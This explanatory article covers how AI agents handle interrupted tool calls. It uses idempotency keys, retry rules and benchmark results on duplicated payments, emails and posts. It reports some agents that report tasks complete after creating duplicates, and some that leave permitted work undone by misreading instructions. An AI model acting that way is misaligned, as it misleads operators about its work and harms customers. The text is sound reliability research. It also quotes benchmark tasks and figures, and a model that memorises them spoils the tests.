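# How AI agents behave after an interrupted action: retrying, stopping and handing over

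## What happens when an agent's action is interrupted?

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call. Its tools may search a folder, run a program, charge a card, send an email or delete a file. Normally every call returns a result, but occasionally one does not, because the connection timed out, the machine crashed, a person pressed stop or nobody answered a request for approval. The charge or email may still have gone through, and the agent has to choose its next step without knowing whether it did.

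*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) notes that a client on a network cannot tell a lost request from a lost acknowledgement, and that engineers long ago settled on remedies built into the interface between programs. Agents face the same ambiguity, often without those remedies, and a language model now decides what to do next, where fixed code used to. Research on how models make this decision is recent, mostly 2026 preprints that use simulated payment, mail and deployment services.

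### The agent loop and a 1,200-dollar renewal

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, known as the *harness*, assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of available tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with either a final answer or a *tool call*, which names an operation and gives its arguments. The harness runs the operation, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. Each call and its output share an identifier. Codex sends the full history with every request, and that history is the model's only record of its past actions. An interruption leaves a call in the history with no matching output.

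A permission check comes after the model proposes an action and before the action runs. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which documents the toolkit behind its Claude Code agent, a developer can approve some tools in advance, block others and require approval for the rest.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for recovery after faults, illustrates the danger with a subscription renewal. The model proposes a `process_renewal` call to renew subscription `sub_99` for $1,200. The harness checks the call and sends it to a payment service, which charges the card. Then the network drops the reply, and the agent receives only a timeout. An ordinary retry loop sends the call again at once, and the customer pays twice.

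The charge is an *effect*, a lasting change that a tool call makes outside the agent. Sah and colleagues strictly distinguish the effect from the return value sent to the model, because the network can lose the return value without undoing the charge.

### Where the renewal can break

UndoBench sorts faults by when they occur relative to the action's effect. Its earliest phase covers every failure before the service begins to change anything, such as a failed connection or an address that does not resolve. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), a preprint that injects faults into a single agent runtime, divides this phase further. The runtime may crash after it reserves an entry for the action in its own ledger but before it sends anything, or after it marks the action as in flight but before the effect occurs. If the action is a payment, the customer has paid nothing in either case, but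 the ledger holds an unfinished entry, and nobody can tell from that entry alone whether the money moved.

An action can also fail partway through. A subscription renewal may involve a charge, a new expiry date and an invoice, and if it fails after the charge, the customer has paid but the subscription still lapses. In one UndoBench workflow, the interrupted operation left behind a lock file that made the next Git command fail. In Li's sandbox, Limbo, a batch of database rows times out after the first half has been written. Repeating the whole batch would duplicate those rows, and skipping it would lose the rest.

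The dropped reply in the renewal example is a *lost acknowledgement*, meaning the action took effect but the confirmation never reached the agent. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), which proposes handling agents' actions through database-style transactions, labels the client's position at this point "OUTCOME UNKNOWN".

The last point at which an action can be interrupted is after the reply arrives and before the harness saves it. If the harness crashes then, the restarted agent finds a call with no answer in its history, although the answer did arrive. A user's bug report on Cursor's command-line agent, *`tool_call:completed` event lost after connection reconnect in `stream-json` mode*, describes a related fault. The connection drops while a tool call is open, the agent resumes from a checkpoint, and the event that marks the call as complete never appears in the output stream. A program that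 follows the agent through that stream therefore has no record that the call finished. Sah and colleagues include the gap between reply and saving in their scheme, along with faults during an attempt to undo an earlier action, but they tested neither. Their harness could not faithfully reproduce the gap.

One exception to this sequence is a *late commit*, in which the harness stops waiting for a request that the service is still processing, and the action takes effect afterwards. The customer's 1,200-dollar payment, for example, goes through a minute after the timeout. Limbo simulates this with a fixed delay of 90 seconds in one setting and delays from 40 seconds to two hours in another.

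A timeout is therefore consistent with at least three possibilities: the charge never happened and never will, it has happened, or it is about to happen. An agent that cannot tell which is true faces an *unknown outcome*. Li built the sandbox so that the timeout message is byte-for-byte identical in all three cases, then checked whether the models could still tell them apart. On 136 matched pairs of worlds that differed only in whether the write had gone through, the agent's first action after the timeout matched 87% of the time. Two separate runs of the same world matched 82% of the time, so the models had picked up no hidden clue. In Limbo, a generic server error (HTTP 500) is just as ambiguous, but a rate limit or "service unavailable" reply means the write did not happen.

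### What the model sees next

If the harness passes on a timeout or server error, the model usually receives the error text in place of the result. But many client libraries resend failed requests automatically, and Li imitated their defaults with a layer that silently retries up to three times. If a later attempt succeeds, the model receives an ordinary success message, with no sign that several requests were sent. A customer can therefore be charged twice even though the model made only one call.

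A crash ends the agent's loop, and the model can respond only after some process restarts it from the stored *transcript*, the sequence of messages, calls and results. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery*, the documentation for an agent framework named Think, explains that the transcript can hold a call with no settled result, which the model's provider may reject. Think therefore rewrites the open call as one that returned an error, partly so that the model does not silently run it again. *Session Transcript Corruption*, a set of third-party notes on the open-source agent OpenClaw, describes a similar repair in which the harness inserts an artificial error result stating that the real one is missing from the session history. Both repairs make the transcript usable, but they don't show whether the interrupted call took effect. For example, if the crash came after a card was charged, a model that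 takes "error" to mean the charge did not happen will be wrong.

Models send their replies piece by piece, and the stream can break while the model is still writing a call. The harness then has only part of a request, perhaps the subscription number without the amount, and cannot run it, so the call has no effect. The problem is how the harness records the interruption. *When Your Agent's Tool Call Vanishes Mid-Stream*, Wu Long's blog post about OpenClaw's issue 53109, describes a session that moved on after such a break. When asked later whether the work was done, the agent could see that it had started and assume it had finished, or try again and hit the same network timeout. Varuu-0 (2026), in *fix: resolve silent agent termination on stream drop*, a change proposed for the coding agent Kilo Code, traced a related fault to the loop, which treated a dropped connection as a successful end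 of the turn.

In its developer documentation, Atlassian recommends checking that the stream ended with the usual marker giving the reason for finishing. A missing marker suggests that the reply is broken. To repair it, Atlassian suggests sending the model the original instruction together with the fragment. Atlassian has observed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 then typically either continues writing or explains that the fragment already fulfilled the instruction. That explanation would be false for a half-written payment call, though it may well be true for a cut-off paragraph.

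Wu Long advises counting any call without a result as failed, because a wrongly reported failure is annoying but recoverable. This is right for a call that the model never finished writing. It is bad advice for a call that the harness sent, because the action may have taken effect even though no result came back, and reporting it as failed could prompt a second charge of 1,200 dollars.

Pressing stop doesn't necessarily halt everything an agent has started. tianpan.co's *The Streaming Abort That Left the Side Effect Billable* (2026) describes a user who presses stop 200 milliseconds into a turn that has already called a tool. The web server logs a disconnected client, and the streaming layer stops forwarding text. The agent's runtime may cancel at its next opportunity, wait for the tool to return, or ignore the signal. If the tool's request has already reached a payment service, none of these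 responses recalls it. The model's output can also keep arriving after the cancellation. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) aborted 18 requests on vLLM, a widely used model server, and found that 170 tokens (word fragments) of abandoned output still reached the receiving program. The model typically receives information about the stop only with the user's next message, along with whatever the harness kept of the interrupted turn.

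A refused approval is clearer. The harness never sends the call, so the call has no effect, and the model receives a rejection message as the tool result. According to Anthropic, the model typically then tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. If nobody answers an approval request, the loop pauses and the model receives nothing until the harness supplies a response. In Anthropic's default mode, a call that needs approval counts as refused if the developer has not supplied a function to handle such requests. Cloudflare lets a program wait for pending approvals up to a time limit. It also lets developers convert an unanswered question to the user into plain text, so the model reads it as conversation rather than as a failed tool call.

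### The possible responses

Suppose the renewal has timed out and a look at the list of charges shows nothing. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, score an agent's decision at exactly this point by replaying it in every world that fits the evidence. Much depends on whether the request carried an *idempotency key*, an identifier by which the service recognises repeats of a request and carries it out only once. Their simulated tasks create software issues, releases and the like. Carried over to the renewal, their scoring gives these numbers of charges once everything has settled:

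| Decision after the timeout | The original request failed for good | The original is still running | The original succeeded, but the list lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeat with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, or leave the matter open | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop and mark the matter as finished | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues weight the three worlds equally in scoring, so the table does not show how often each occurs in practice.

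*Repeating* a request is right when the original has certainly failed without taking effect, or when the repeat carries the original key and the service still honours it. Otherwise the agent risks a *duplicate effect*. Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later refunds the money, because the customer was still charged twice. Xu points out that a key doesn't help if the service ignores it.

A *read-back* is a query made after the interruption to see whether the action took effect. If the charge appears in the list, the agent can skip the repeat. If it does not appear, the list may be out of date or the charge may still be on its way, and Li proves that checking alone cannot rule out a duplicate unless some limit on the delay is known. In Limbo, for example, the search over sent mail lags by 120 seconds. Some services offer nothing to check, such as a social platform in Limbo that has no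 way to list posts.

Waiting helps when the service finishes or abandons every request within a known time, because the agent can check after that time and know whether the request succeeded. If the request failed at the start, waiting achieves nothing, and the subscription may lapse in the meantime.

*Stopping* is the right response when approval is refused or when retrying won't fix an outage. After a timeout, stopping can leave the customer without a renewal or with an unrecorded charge. Stopping differs from continuing as if the call had worked, which Xu observes may hide the fact that the action never happened.

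*Escalation* hands the decision to a person. It is most useful when the person can check what happened and the agent cannot. The operator in Limbo can see what happened to each failed write and answers after 15 simulated minutes. In one test condition the operator never answers, so an agent that only waits for a reply makes no further progress on the renewal.

An agent may also *summarise* its work for a colleague, a later session or itself. Agents routinely write summaries for themselves because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Bolin describes how Codex replaces a long history with a shorter one when it nears that limit, which is called *compaction*. A good summary of the renewal would record that the call timed out, that its outcome is unknown and which key it carried. If the agent writes "renewed" instead, whoever continues has no reason to check. If it leaves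 out the attempt, or only the key, the next session may send a new request for 1,200 dollars that the payment service cannot recognise as a repeat.

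## When is it safe to repeat an action whose outcome is unknown?

Suppose an agent emails a customer, receives a timeout, searches the sent folder and finds nothing. In Li's sandbox the sent folder runs up to 120 seconds behind, and a delayed email goes out 90 seconds after the request. If the agent searches one minute after sending, the folder can be empty in three different worlds:

- The request has failed and will never produce an email.
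- The request is still in flight, and the email will go out in half a minute.
- The email has gone out, but the folder does not list it yet.

Resending is right only if the request has failed. If the email went out at once or was delayed, the customer gets it twice. A search at 130 seconds would find an email that went out at once, because the folder has updated by then, but a delayed email may not appear until 210 seconds. Li calls such outcomes observation-equivalent because the agent gets the same response to its request and the same results from every search it makes before the effect becomes visible.

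### A rule for retrying

Liu and colleagues allow a retry on either of two grounds. The service may guarantee that repeating the same operation with the same key creates no further effect. Or the evidence may prove that the original request has ended without an effect and cannot take effect later. In symbols:

AdmitRetry(a; o, c) = ProtectedReplay(a, c) ∨ ∀w ∈ W(o, c) [Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w)]

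The proposed retry is *a*, including its key, if it has one, and *o* is what the agent has observed. The contract *c* is what the service guarantees about its keys and lookups, and W(o, c) is the set of worlds that fit both the observation and the contract. The formula holds when a valid key protects the retry, or when the original action has finished and left no effect in every world in W(o, c).

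After a timeout and an empty search, all three worlds remain in W, the set of worlds that fit the observations and the contract. In one, the request is still in flight, and in another, the email was sent but is missing from the folder, so only an idempotency key could justify resending. If the observations contradict the contract, no world fits and W is empty. The formula would then approve any retry, because a claim about every member of an empty set is automatically true. Liu and colleagues therefore require the caller to reject the contradiction.

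An authoritative lookup provides better evidence than an empty search. In one simulator, this lookup reads the state of the original operation and returns "not executed" only once that operation has permanently failed. *When AI Agents Commit* sets the same standard for releasing a permission that an outside party has reserved for a transaction. The issuer needs proof that the transaction can never commit, and a timeout or missing receipt is not enough. Without that proof, the reservation may stay locked indefinitely, which is inconvenient but does not duplicate the transaction.

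The rule judges the decision and not how it happened to turn out. An agent that resends after an empty search will sometimes produce exactly one email, but only because it was lucky. Liu and colleagues' scoring table, now with the rule's verdict on each decision, separates the two:

| Decision | Does the rule allow the retry? | Request failed for good | Request still in flight | Effect exists, read out of date |
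|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat with the original key | Yes | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Repeat with a new key or none | No | Correct by luck | Duplicate | Duplicate |
| Wait, or leave the matter open | Not a retry | Omission | One effect, matter still open | One effect, matter still open |
| Stop and mark the matter as finished | Not a retry | Omission | One effect | One effect |

If the three worlds are equally likely, an unprotected retry creates a duplicate in two cases out of three, and not retrying omits the work in one out of three. Liu and colleagues don't assign a cost to either error, so the following calculation is not theirs. If a duplicate costs D and an omission costs M, retrying costs 2D/3 on average and not retrying costs M/3. Retrying is therefore cheaper only if M is more than twice D. For example, if a double charge costs a company $50 in refund fees and support time,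 an unprotected retry is cheaper only if a lapsed subscription would cost it more than $100.

The threshold depends strongly on the equal weights. Suppose instead that nine in ten timeouts followed by an empty search come from requests that failed for good. The expected harm is then D/10 from retrying and 9M/10 from not retrying, so retrying does less harm on average as long as a duplicate is less than nine times as bad as an omission. Retrying can be a sensible risk in that case, but Liu and colleagues would still score it as unsupported.

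Some actions need no key because repeating them changes nothing. Setting a subscription's expiry date to 1 November twice leaves the same date, and in Li's sandbox a second refund of the same charge returns an error and moves no money. The main danger is that a late repeat overwrites someone else's newer change. In the sandbox's ticket system, the agent can guard against this by naming the status it expects, and the system applies the update only if the ticket still has that status.

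### Why checking is not enough

An agent can check for the action's effect and resend the request only if the effect is missing. This works whenever the effect is visible by the time the agent checks, which includes the ordinary case where the action succeeded but the acknowledgement was lost. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) build such a checker in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* and acknowledge that, without idempotency keys, there is still a small window in which duplicates can occur. The length of that window depends on how long the service can delay a request, so if a request can sit in a queue for an hour, the window is an hour long.

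Li's first proposition concerns an action that creates a new effect each time it runs, on a service that accepts no keys. The request times out at time t₀, then either never runs or runs at t₀ + δ. New effects take a time λ to show up in searches. According to the proposition, any policy that acts only on what it observes, and always completes the task within time T if the request never runs, is certain to create a duplicate if the request runs at t₀ + δ with δ greater than T + λ.

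If the request never ran, only a resend can complete the task, so the policy must resend by t₀ + T. In the delayed world, nothing becomes visible until t₀ + δ + λ, which is later than t₀ + T. The policy's observations up to the resend are therefore the same in both worlds, so it also resends in the delayed world, and the original request then runs as well.

Suppose an agent always finishes within ten minutes (T) and searches lag by two minutes (λ). Li's condition covers every delay (δ) longer than twelve minutes, but the proof requires only that δ + λ > T, so a delay of just over eight minutes is enough to cause a duplicate.

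Choosing at random whether to act doesn't help either. *When AI Agents Commit* proves a related result for a gate that decides whether to let a change through. If the gate can't distinguish two histories, and the change is valid in only one of them, then a gate that has any chance of approving the change when it is valid also has a chance of approving it when it is invalid. By the same reasoning, an agent that must never send the email twice can never resend it while it can't tell whether the first one was sent.

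Li's result assumes that the agent's policy always completes the task and that no search reveals a request in flight. It therefore doesn't apply to an agent that is willing to leave the email unsent. It also doesn't apply if the service has a status page that reliably lists the request as "pending", because the agent can then tell the two worlds apart and wait until the status changes.

### Waiting, or asking a person

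If the service guarantees a maximum delay Δ, an agent can also wait until t₀ + Δ + λ, where λ is the search lag. Any effect is visible by then, so the agent searches again and resends only if it still finds nothing. With a maximum delay of 90 seconds and a search lag of 120 seconds, it must wait 210 seconds.

One of the two terms is easy to forget. The documentation in Li's sandbox mentions the 120-second lag, and agents there often waited that long after the error message before checking again. But the lag starts when the email goes out, and the agents couldn't know when that was, so they checked too early and sent a second copy.

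Li measured how much the assumed limit on the delay matters in an exploratory test with four models. The harness intercepted each resend, held it until the assumed limit plus the search lag had passed, and checked again. The true delay was 90 seconds. The required effects occurred exactly once in 43% of runs when the harness assumed a limit of 60 seconds, and in 99% when it assumed 120 seconds. Li then drew the delays from a range of 40 seconds to two hours. An assumed limit of one hour covered 82% of these simulated delays, and 84% of runs had the same correct result. Runs took an average of 50 simulated minutes.

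Because those delays stop at two hours, waiting two hours plus the lag would have been safe in the sandbox, though few users would put up with it. If a service has no maximum delay, no wait is long enough to make repeating the action safe. Li notes that few services document a maximum, and none of the sandbox's tools do. Without a documented maximum, any limit an agent chooses is a guess, even a long one.

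Escalating to Li's simulated operator also shows whether the email was sent, because a 90-second delay has long passed by the time the operator answers. A colleague who can only check the same sent folder can't tell any better than the agent. Escalation is consistent with Li's proof because the agent is no longer trying to complete the task alone. If the original request failed and nobody answers the escalation, the customer never gets the email.

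### Repeating with the same key

An agent that sends a key with its request doesn't need to find out whether the first attempt took effect before retrying. Li's second proposition is that the agent produces the effect exactly once if it resends the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement. This assumes that the service acts on each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped.

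Every copy of the request carries the same key, so at most one copy has an effect. The agent keeps resending until the service confirms, so at least one copy does. Together, these facts prove that the request takes effect exactly once.

If the agent repeats the 1,200-dollar renewal with the original key, the card is charged only once. If the original request never ran, the repeat makes the charge. If it ran but the reply was lost, the service returns the stored result. If it is still in flight, whichever copy the service carries out first makes the charge and the other does nothing. The key also prevents a second charge when the network delivers a single request twice. That fault produces no error message, so the agent has to attach the key to the first request. Li's runs are consistent with this, since none of the 432 resends that kept the original key after a late commit led to a duplicate.

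The agent might not receive an acknowledgement, though. If the payment service stays down all day, the agent can safely retry but still doesn't know whether the customer has paid. Xu also warns that suppressing duplicates does not make an outcome knowable.

### When a key does not protect

The assumption that a service carries out an action at most once per key must hold even while the original request is still running. Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, simulates a service that violates this assumption. When a request arrives, the service looks for a completed action with the same key, but it does not reserve keys for unfinished requests, so a retry that arrives before the original finishes can repeat the action.

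On such a service, the renewal request arrives and passes the check because there is no completed charge under its key, but then it stalls. The agent times out and resends the request with the same key. There is still no completed charge, so the service accepts the repeat and charges the card. The original request then resumes and charges the card again, without rechecking the key. This double charge happens even though the agent met every requirement that Li's proposition places on it.

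Retinraj ran every possible sequence of up to four actions through the simulation, 25,209 in all, under several recovery policies. A policy that reused the original key on every resend produced no duplicates when the service reserved keys on arrival, but 4,110 sequences ended in a duplicate when the service checked only completed actions. Reusing the key is therefore not enough on its own to prevent duplicates. These counts are not failure rates, because real agents do not choose evenly among the sequences, and Retinraj did not test a production service.

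A stricter policy also requires a status check to find no trace of the original request before the agent can resend it. This policy prevented every duplicate on the weaker service when the check correctly reported pending requests, so a good status check can make up for a weak key system. When the check was out of date and reported a pending request as absent, 171 sequences ended in a duplicate.

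Agents sometimes resend a request while it is still pending. In 1,296 runs that began with a pending request, Retinraj found six in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna read the pending status and then proposed the original action again with its original key. None caused harm, because the service reserved keys and a safeguard blocked five of them. When Retinraj replayed the same actions on the weaker service with that safeguard off, all six created duplicates.

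*When AI Agents Commit* describes a design that makes it safe to repeat a request when the change is inside one database. The database inserts the request's unique identifier in the same transaction that makes the change. A second request with that identifier has to wait until the first transaction ends. If the first succeeded, the second gets the first one's receipt, and if the first failed, the second may proceed. The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the database, so if the change is a charge at an outside bank, the bank has to recognise repeats too.

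A key can also fail because the agent used it wrongly or the service ignored it. The publishing tool in Li's sandbox accepts a key for posts on four social platforms, but only Mastodon acts on it. If the first attempt had no key, adding one to the second does not prevent a duplicate, because the service has nothing to match it against. Changing the key between attempts causes the same problem. Some agents in the sandbox added "-retry1" to the original key, which turned the repeat into a new request.

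Keys also expire. Under the Internet Engineering Task Force's draft standard for idempotency keys, services keep each key for a limited time. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), a preprint on payment systems, points out that the draft lets the service decide how long and does not explain how a client can confirm that its retries fit within that time. The longest delay between two attempts has to be shorter than the key's lifetime. If the service counts from the first request, the whole series of attempts has to fit within that lifetime.

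*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposed design for business tools, keeps idempotency keys for 24 hours by default, and Liu and colleagues assume the same period. That is long enough for a program that retries within seconds, but agents can pause for much longer. Suppose the renewal times out at six on Friday evening and the agent resumes at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later. The service has deleted the key by then, so it treats the repeat as a new charge. Resending would now be justified only with proof that the original request failed for good. Liu and colleagues' simulator has no clock, so their tests don't show how models handle an expired key.

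A repeated request must also match the original. Li's simulated billing service follows the payment company Stripe: it returns the original charge if a request reuses a key with the same details, and rejects the request if the details differ. Fixed code resends identical data, but a language model may reword the request, turning "October renewal" into "Renewal for October". The rejection itself is harmless, but the agent may mistake it for a technical obstacle and try again with a new key, which could create a second charge.

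Software can compute the key so that the model doesn't have to remember it, but the inputs to the key then determine which requests count as repeats. Mansoor and colleagues derive the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its full content and a time interval. A retry therefore gets a different key if its memo is reworded, if it falls into the next interval, or if it comes from an agent with a new identity. *Agent-First Tool API* uses only selected fields, so a reworded memo need not change the key. But if those fields are the customer and the amount, and the customer has two subscriptions at $1,200 each, both renewals get the same key. The service treats the second renewal as a repeat and returns the first result, so the second subscription lapses even though the agent received a success message.

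Even a perfect key only prevents duplicates. *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) treats permission to send a request and evidence of its effect as separate requirements, because permission can change while the outcome is still unknown. In the paper's simulated histories, retrying with a stable key passed 31, while checking permission again before the retry passed 36. For example, if a customer cancels a subscription after the timeout and the original request never ran, resending it with the right key will still charge them for the cancelled subscription.

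## How often do models repeat an action that may already have happened?

A study can measure a model's own tendency to repeat an action only if the model chooses what to do after the fault. Often the model has no such choice, because the harness resends or blocks requests automatically or the prompt spells out the steps to take. The study then measures the policy written into the harness or prompt, so a more cautious model might score no better.

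Li tested four models in the Limbo sandbox with and without automatic retries. When the models handled errors themselves, they duplicated an effect in 20%, 23%, 26% and 40% of episodes with a fault. When the harness silently retried failed requests, the rates were 49%, 49%, 49% and 52%. The more careful models lost their advantage because the harness had often sent the second request before the model saw any error.

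Several studies of recovery test policies of this kind. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, a wrapper, not the model, decides whether a retry may go ahead. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) uses blind retrying and immediate stopping as fixed baselines. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) ran agents on a real but isolated installation of GitLab, a code-hosting service, behind software that prevents duplicate writes, so the results cannot show whether the agents would have made any. In one of Gupta's experiments, adding a single automatic retry raised GPT-4o mini's fully successful runs from 44 to 72 out of 144.

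### Limbo's tasks and faults

In Limbo's main experiment, the model makes the choice. It works as an operations agent for an invented company, with tools for six simulated services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Li wrote twelve task templates. In one, the agent charges two or three customers for an invoice and emails the finance team. In the longest, rolling out an urgent software fix takes about ten writes across five services. Every task ends by asking that each action happen exactly once.

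The agent can make up to 40 tool calls. Besides the business tools, it can wait, ask an on-call operator for help, or finish with a report that lists any operations it is unsure about. Its instructions say that the user is unavailable and that it should contact the operator only if it needs the operator to intervene.

Each faulty episode has one fault, attached to one particular write. There are twelve kinds:

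| What the agent receives | What happened to the request |
|---|---|
| Timeout | It never ran; it ran but the reply was lost; it runs 90 seconds later; or it runs between 40 seconds and two hours later |
| Server error (HTTP 500) | It never ran, or it ran |
| Timeout on a batch of database rows | The first half ran |
| Success | It ran twice |
| "Service unavailable", a rate limit, a lasting outage, or a rejection because a field has a new name | It never ran |

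Every model faces the same fault on the same write in the same simulated world, so their results can be compared directly. A program, rather than a language model, grades each episode from a ledger of every effect that occurred.

Li ran nine models from five companies through 7,484 episodes in a minimal harness, using every fault except the one with the variable delay. Further experiments added three production harnesses (GitHub's Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI), different instructions and safeguards, for a total of 25,930 episodes.

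### Duplicates by model and fault

When a write had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six models that Li classes as frontier models duplicated the write in 0.5% of episodes. Two weaker models, MAI-Code 1.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, did so in 18%. When the server returned an error even though the write had gone through, the frontier models duplicated it in 8% of episodes and the weaker ones in 47%. The frontier models' duplication rate rose to 56% when the request was still in flight and 74% when the network delivered it twice.

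The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate for each model. GPT-4.1 completed only 87% of its planned episodes, so Li leaves it out of the group averages.

| Model | Lost reply, misleading server error or partial batch | Request still in flight | Request delivered twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
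| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

The last column is almost the same for eight of the nine models because a double delivery produces no error, so the models never had to decide whether to retry. The 74% mostly reflects how many of the sandbox's writes have no protection against double delivery. Such duplicates are a danger to anyone who deploys an agent, but the figure isn't evidence that models are quick to retry.

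When a request is still in flight, the model can choose whether to repeat it. Frontier models' repeat rates range from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. The 95% intervals are wide, but those for Astra (13% to 42%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (51% to 82%) don't overlap.

Li also estimated how much of the variation in duplicates was due to the model and how much to the service's contract, such as whether it accepts keys. For faults that an immediate check can resolve, the model accounted for 53% of the explained variation and the contract for 30%. For requests in flight and double deliveries combined, the model accounted for 8% and the contract for 81%. The 8% probably understates the model's influence on requests in flight, because half of that comparison is double deliveries, where the model has almost no influence.

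Duplicates were rare when the service plainly reported that it had not carried out the request (0.4% of episodes), and there were none in episodes without a fault. After a timeout or server error on a request that had never run, the agents completed the task 99% of the time, so they weren't avoiding duplicates simply by giving up.

All these rates come from laboratory tests in which Li chose the faults. They measure the chance of a duplicate once a particular fault has occurred. To estimate how many duplicates to expect, a company would also need to know how often its services produce that fault. For example, if one request in 10,000 took effect after its timeout, a 56% duplicate rate would mean about six duplicates per 100,000 requests.

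### How careful agents still duplicate

In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release. When its LinkedIn post timed out, the agent listed recent posts and then published the announcement again. The second attempt succeeded, so it opened a ticket, emailed the team and reported that the task was complete. The original post then went live 90 seconds after the first attempt, leaving two announcements. Given the same task and fault, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator instead of publishing again, and only one post appeared.

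Both models had checked the list of posts. What separated them was whether they treated the missing post as proof that the request had failed. Resending was common across the episodes with a request in flight:

| What the agent did | Episodes | Share with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the write again within a minute of the timeout | 297 | 69% |
| Waited at least a minute, then sent it again | 123 | 100% |
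| Never sent it again | 84 | 1% |

Waiting looks harmful here partly because the rows cover different kinds of writes. Nearly all the agents that waited were using services whose lists lag and that don't accept a key, while the quick resends include writes that a key protected. The agents that waited also checked too early, because they counted the lag from the error message.

Agents' responses depended heavily on whether they could check if a write had gone through. When a write had taken effect or was about to, frontier models checked the service's list in 96% of episodes if it was up to date and in 89% if it lagged. With no list, they asked the operator in 87%. For writes that create something new each time, the frontier models' duplicate rate was 28% with an up-to-date list, 31% with a lagging one and 13% with none. An unreliable list can lead to more duplicates than no list, because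 the agent relies on it instead of asking the operator. However, the 13% comes from a single tool, posting to X, which is the only write in Limbo without any way to check.

A lagging list can also cause a duplicate after an ordinary lost reply, when the action has already taken effect. Among agents that checked before resending, 13.4% created a duplicate when the list lagged, compared with 0.8% when it was up to date.

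With a request in flight, GPT-6 Sol checked and then resent in 59% of episodes and escalated in 12%. Across all the models, resending without checking was much less common than checking, but agents showed no sign of taking more care when the action was irreversible. After an ambiguous fault, they resent emails and ticket comments, which cannot be recalled, without checking in 9.6% of episodes, and reversible writes in 6.3%. This difference may be due to chance.

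Changing the harness made little difference. The overall duplicate rate was 26% in the minimal harness, 27% in Copilot CLI, 29% in Hermes and 30% in Codex CLI. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in all four, duplicated requests in flight 71% of the time in Copilot CLI and 67% in each of the others. Li gave the production harnesses the same instructions and, where possible, limited them to the sandbox's tools, so the harnesses may differ more in ordinary use.

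### What changes when the instructions change

Few people end a request by asking for every action to happen exactly once. Li removed that sentence for six of the models and repeated the same episodes:

| Fault | Duplicates with the sentence | Duplicates without it |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate check can resolve it | 12% | 22% |
| The request is still in flight | 58% | 71% |
| The network delivers the request twice | 74% | 75% |

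For faults that a check can resolve, the rate of duplicated actions rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for the frontier models when the user gave no warning. The main results therefore probably understate how often agents duplicate actions when they haven't been warned, especially agents running on cheaper models.

The tools' documentation also matters. Removing every statement about how far the lists lag raised duplicates from 22% to 34% on a smaller set of episodes. Adding a warning to each write that repeating it creates a new effect didn't lower the rate, which was 24%. Two rewordings of the general instructions left it at 21% and 22%.

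Retinraj found a case where the wording of a task stopped models from retrying when they should have. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had to recover from an interrupted attempt to send an invoice, open a ticket or charge a card. They could use an accurate status tool to check whether the original request had run. When it had never run, the correct recovery was to check the status and then resend, but the agents completed the task in only 39 of 576 episodes and left the action undone in the rest. After Retinraj added two sentences to the task, they succeeded in all 576.

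One added sentence explained that "exactly one" referred to the number of final effects and not to the number of attempts. The other gave the recovery steps in order. A follow-up tested each sentence separately. In the episodes with neutral error messages, the two models succeeded as follows when the original request had never run:

| Added to the task | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence | 0 of 72 | 9 of 72 |
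| The definition of "exactly one" | 72 of 72 | 70 of 72 |
| The recovery steps | 72 of 72 | 72 of 72 |

The result with the recovery steps shows that the models can follow a written policy. The definition tells us more because it fixed almost every failure while leaving the steps up to the model. The most likely explanation is that the models had interpreted "exactly one" as a limit on attempts, which ruled out a second attempt even when the first had done nothing. In Limbo, a similar phrase reduced duplicates, and agents still completed nearly all the unfinished work. The tasks and most of the models differ between the two studies, so the contrast doesn't isolate the phrase's effect. But it does show that a model can have a low duplicate rate simply because it doesn't retry.

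### A single decision

Liu and colleagues asked models for one decision at a time instead of giving them a long task. The prompt describes a request that timed out, such as creating an issue in a software project, and a lookup that found nothing. It also states that the lookup may be out of date and that repeating the request with its original key is safe. The model can retry without a key, retry with a key of its choice, wait, stop or leave the request unresolved. The correct answer is to retry with the original key, which the prompt supplies.

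The first study tested whether mentioning a second, useless key would confuse the model. An agent could come across one in real work if a log shows the key from another operation. GPT-5.6 Luna always chose the original key when the prompt listed no other. With a second key, its choices depended on how the prompt described that key:

| Description of the useless key | Retried with the original key | Retried with the useless key | Left unresolved |
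|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
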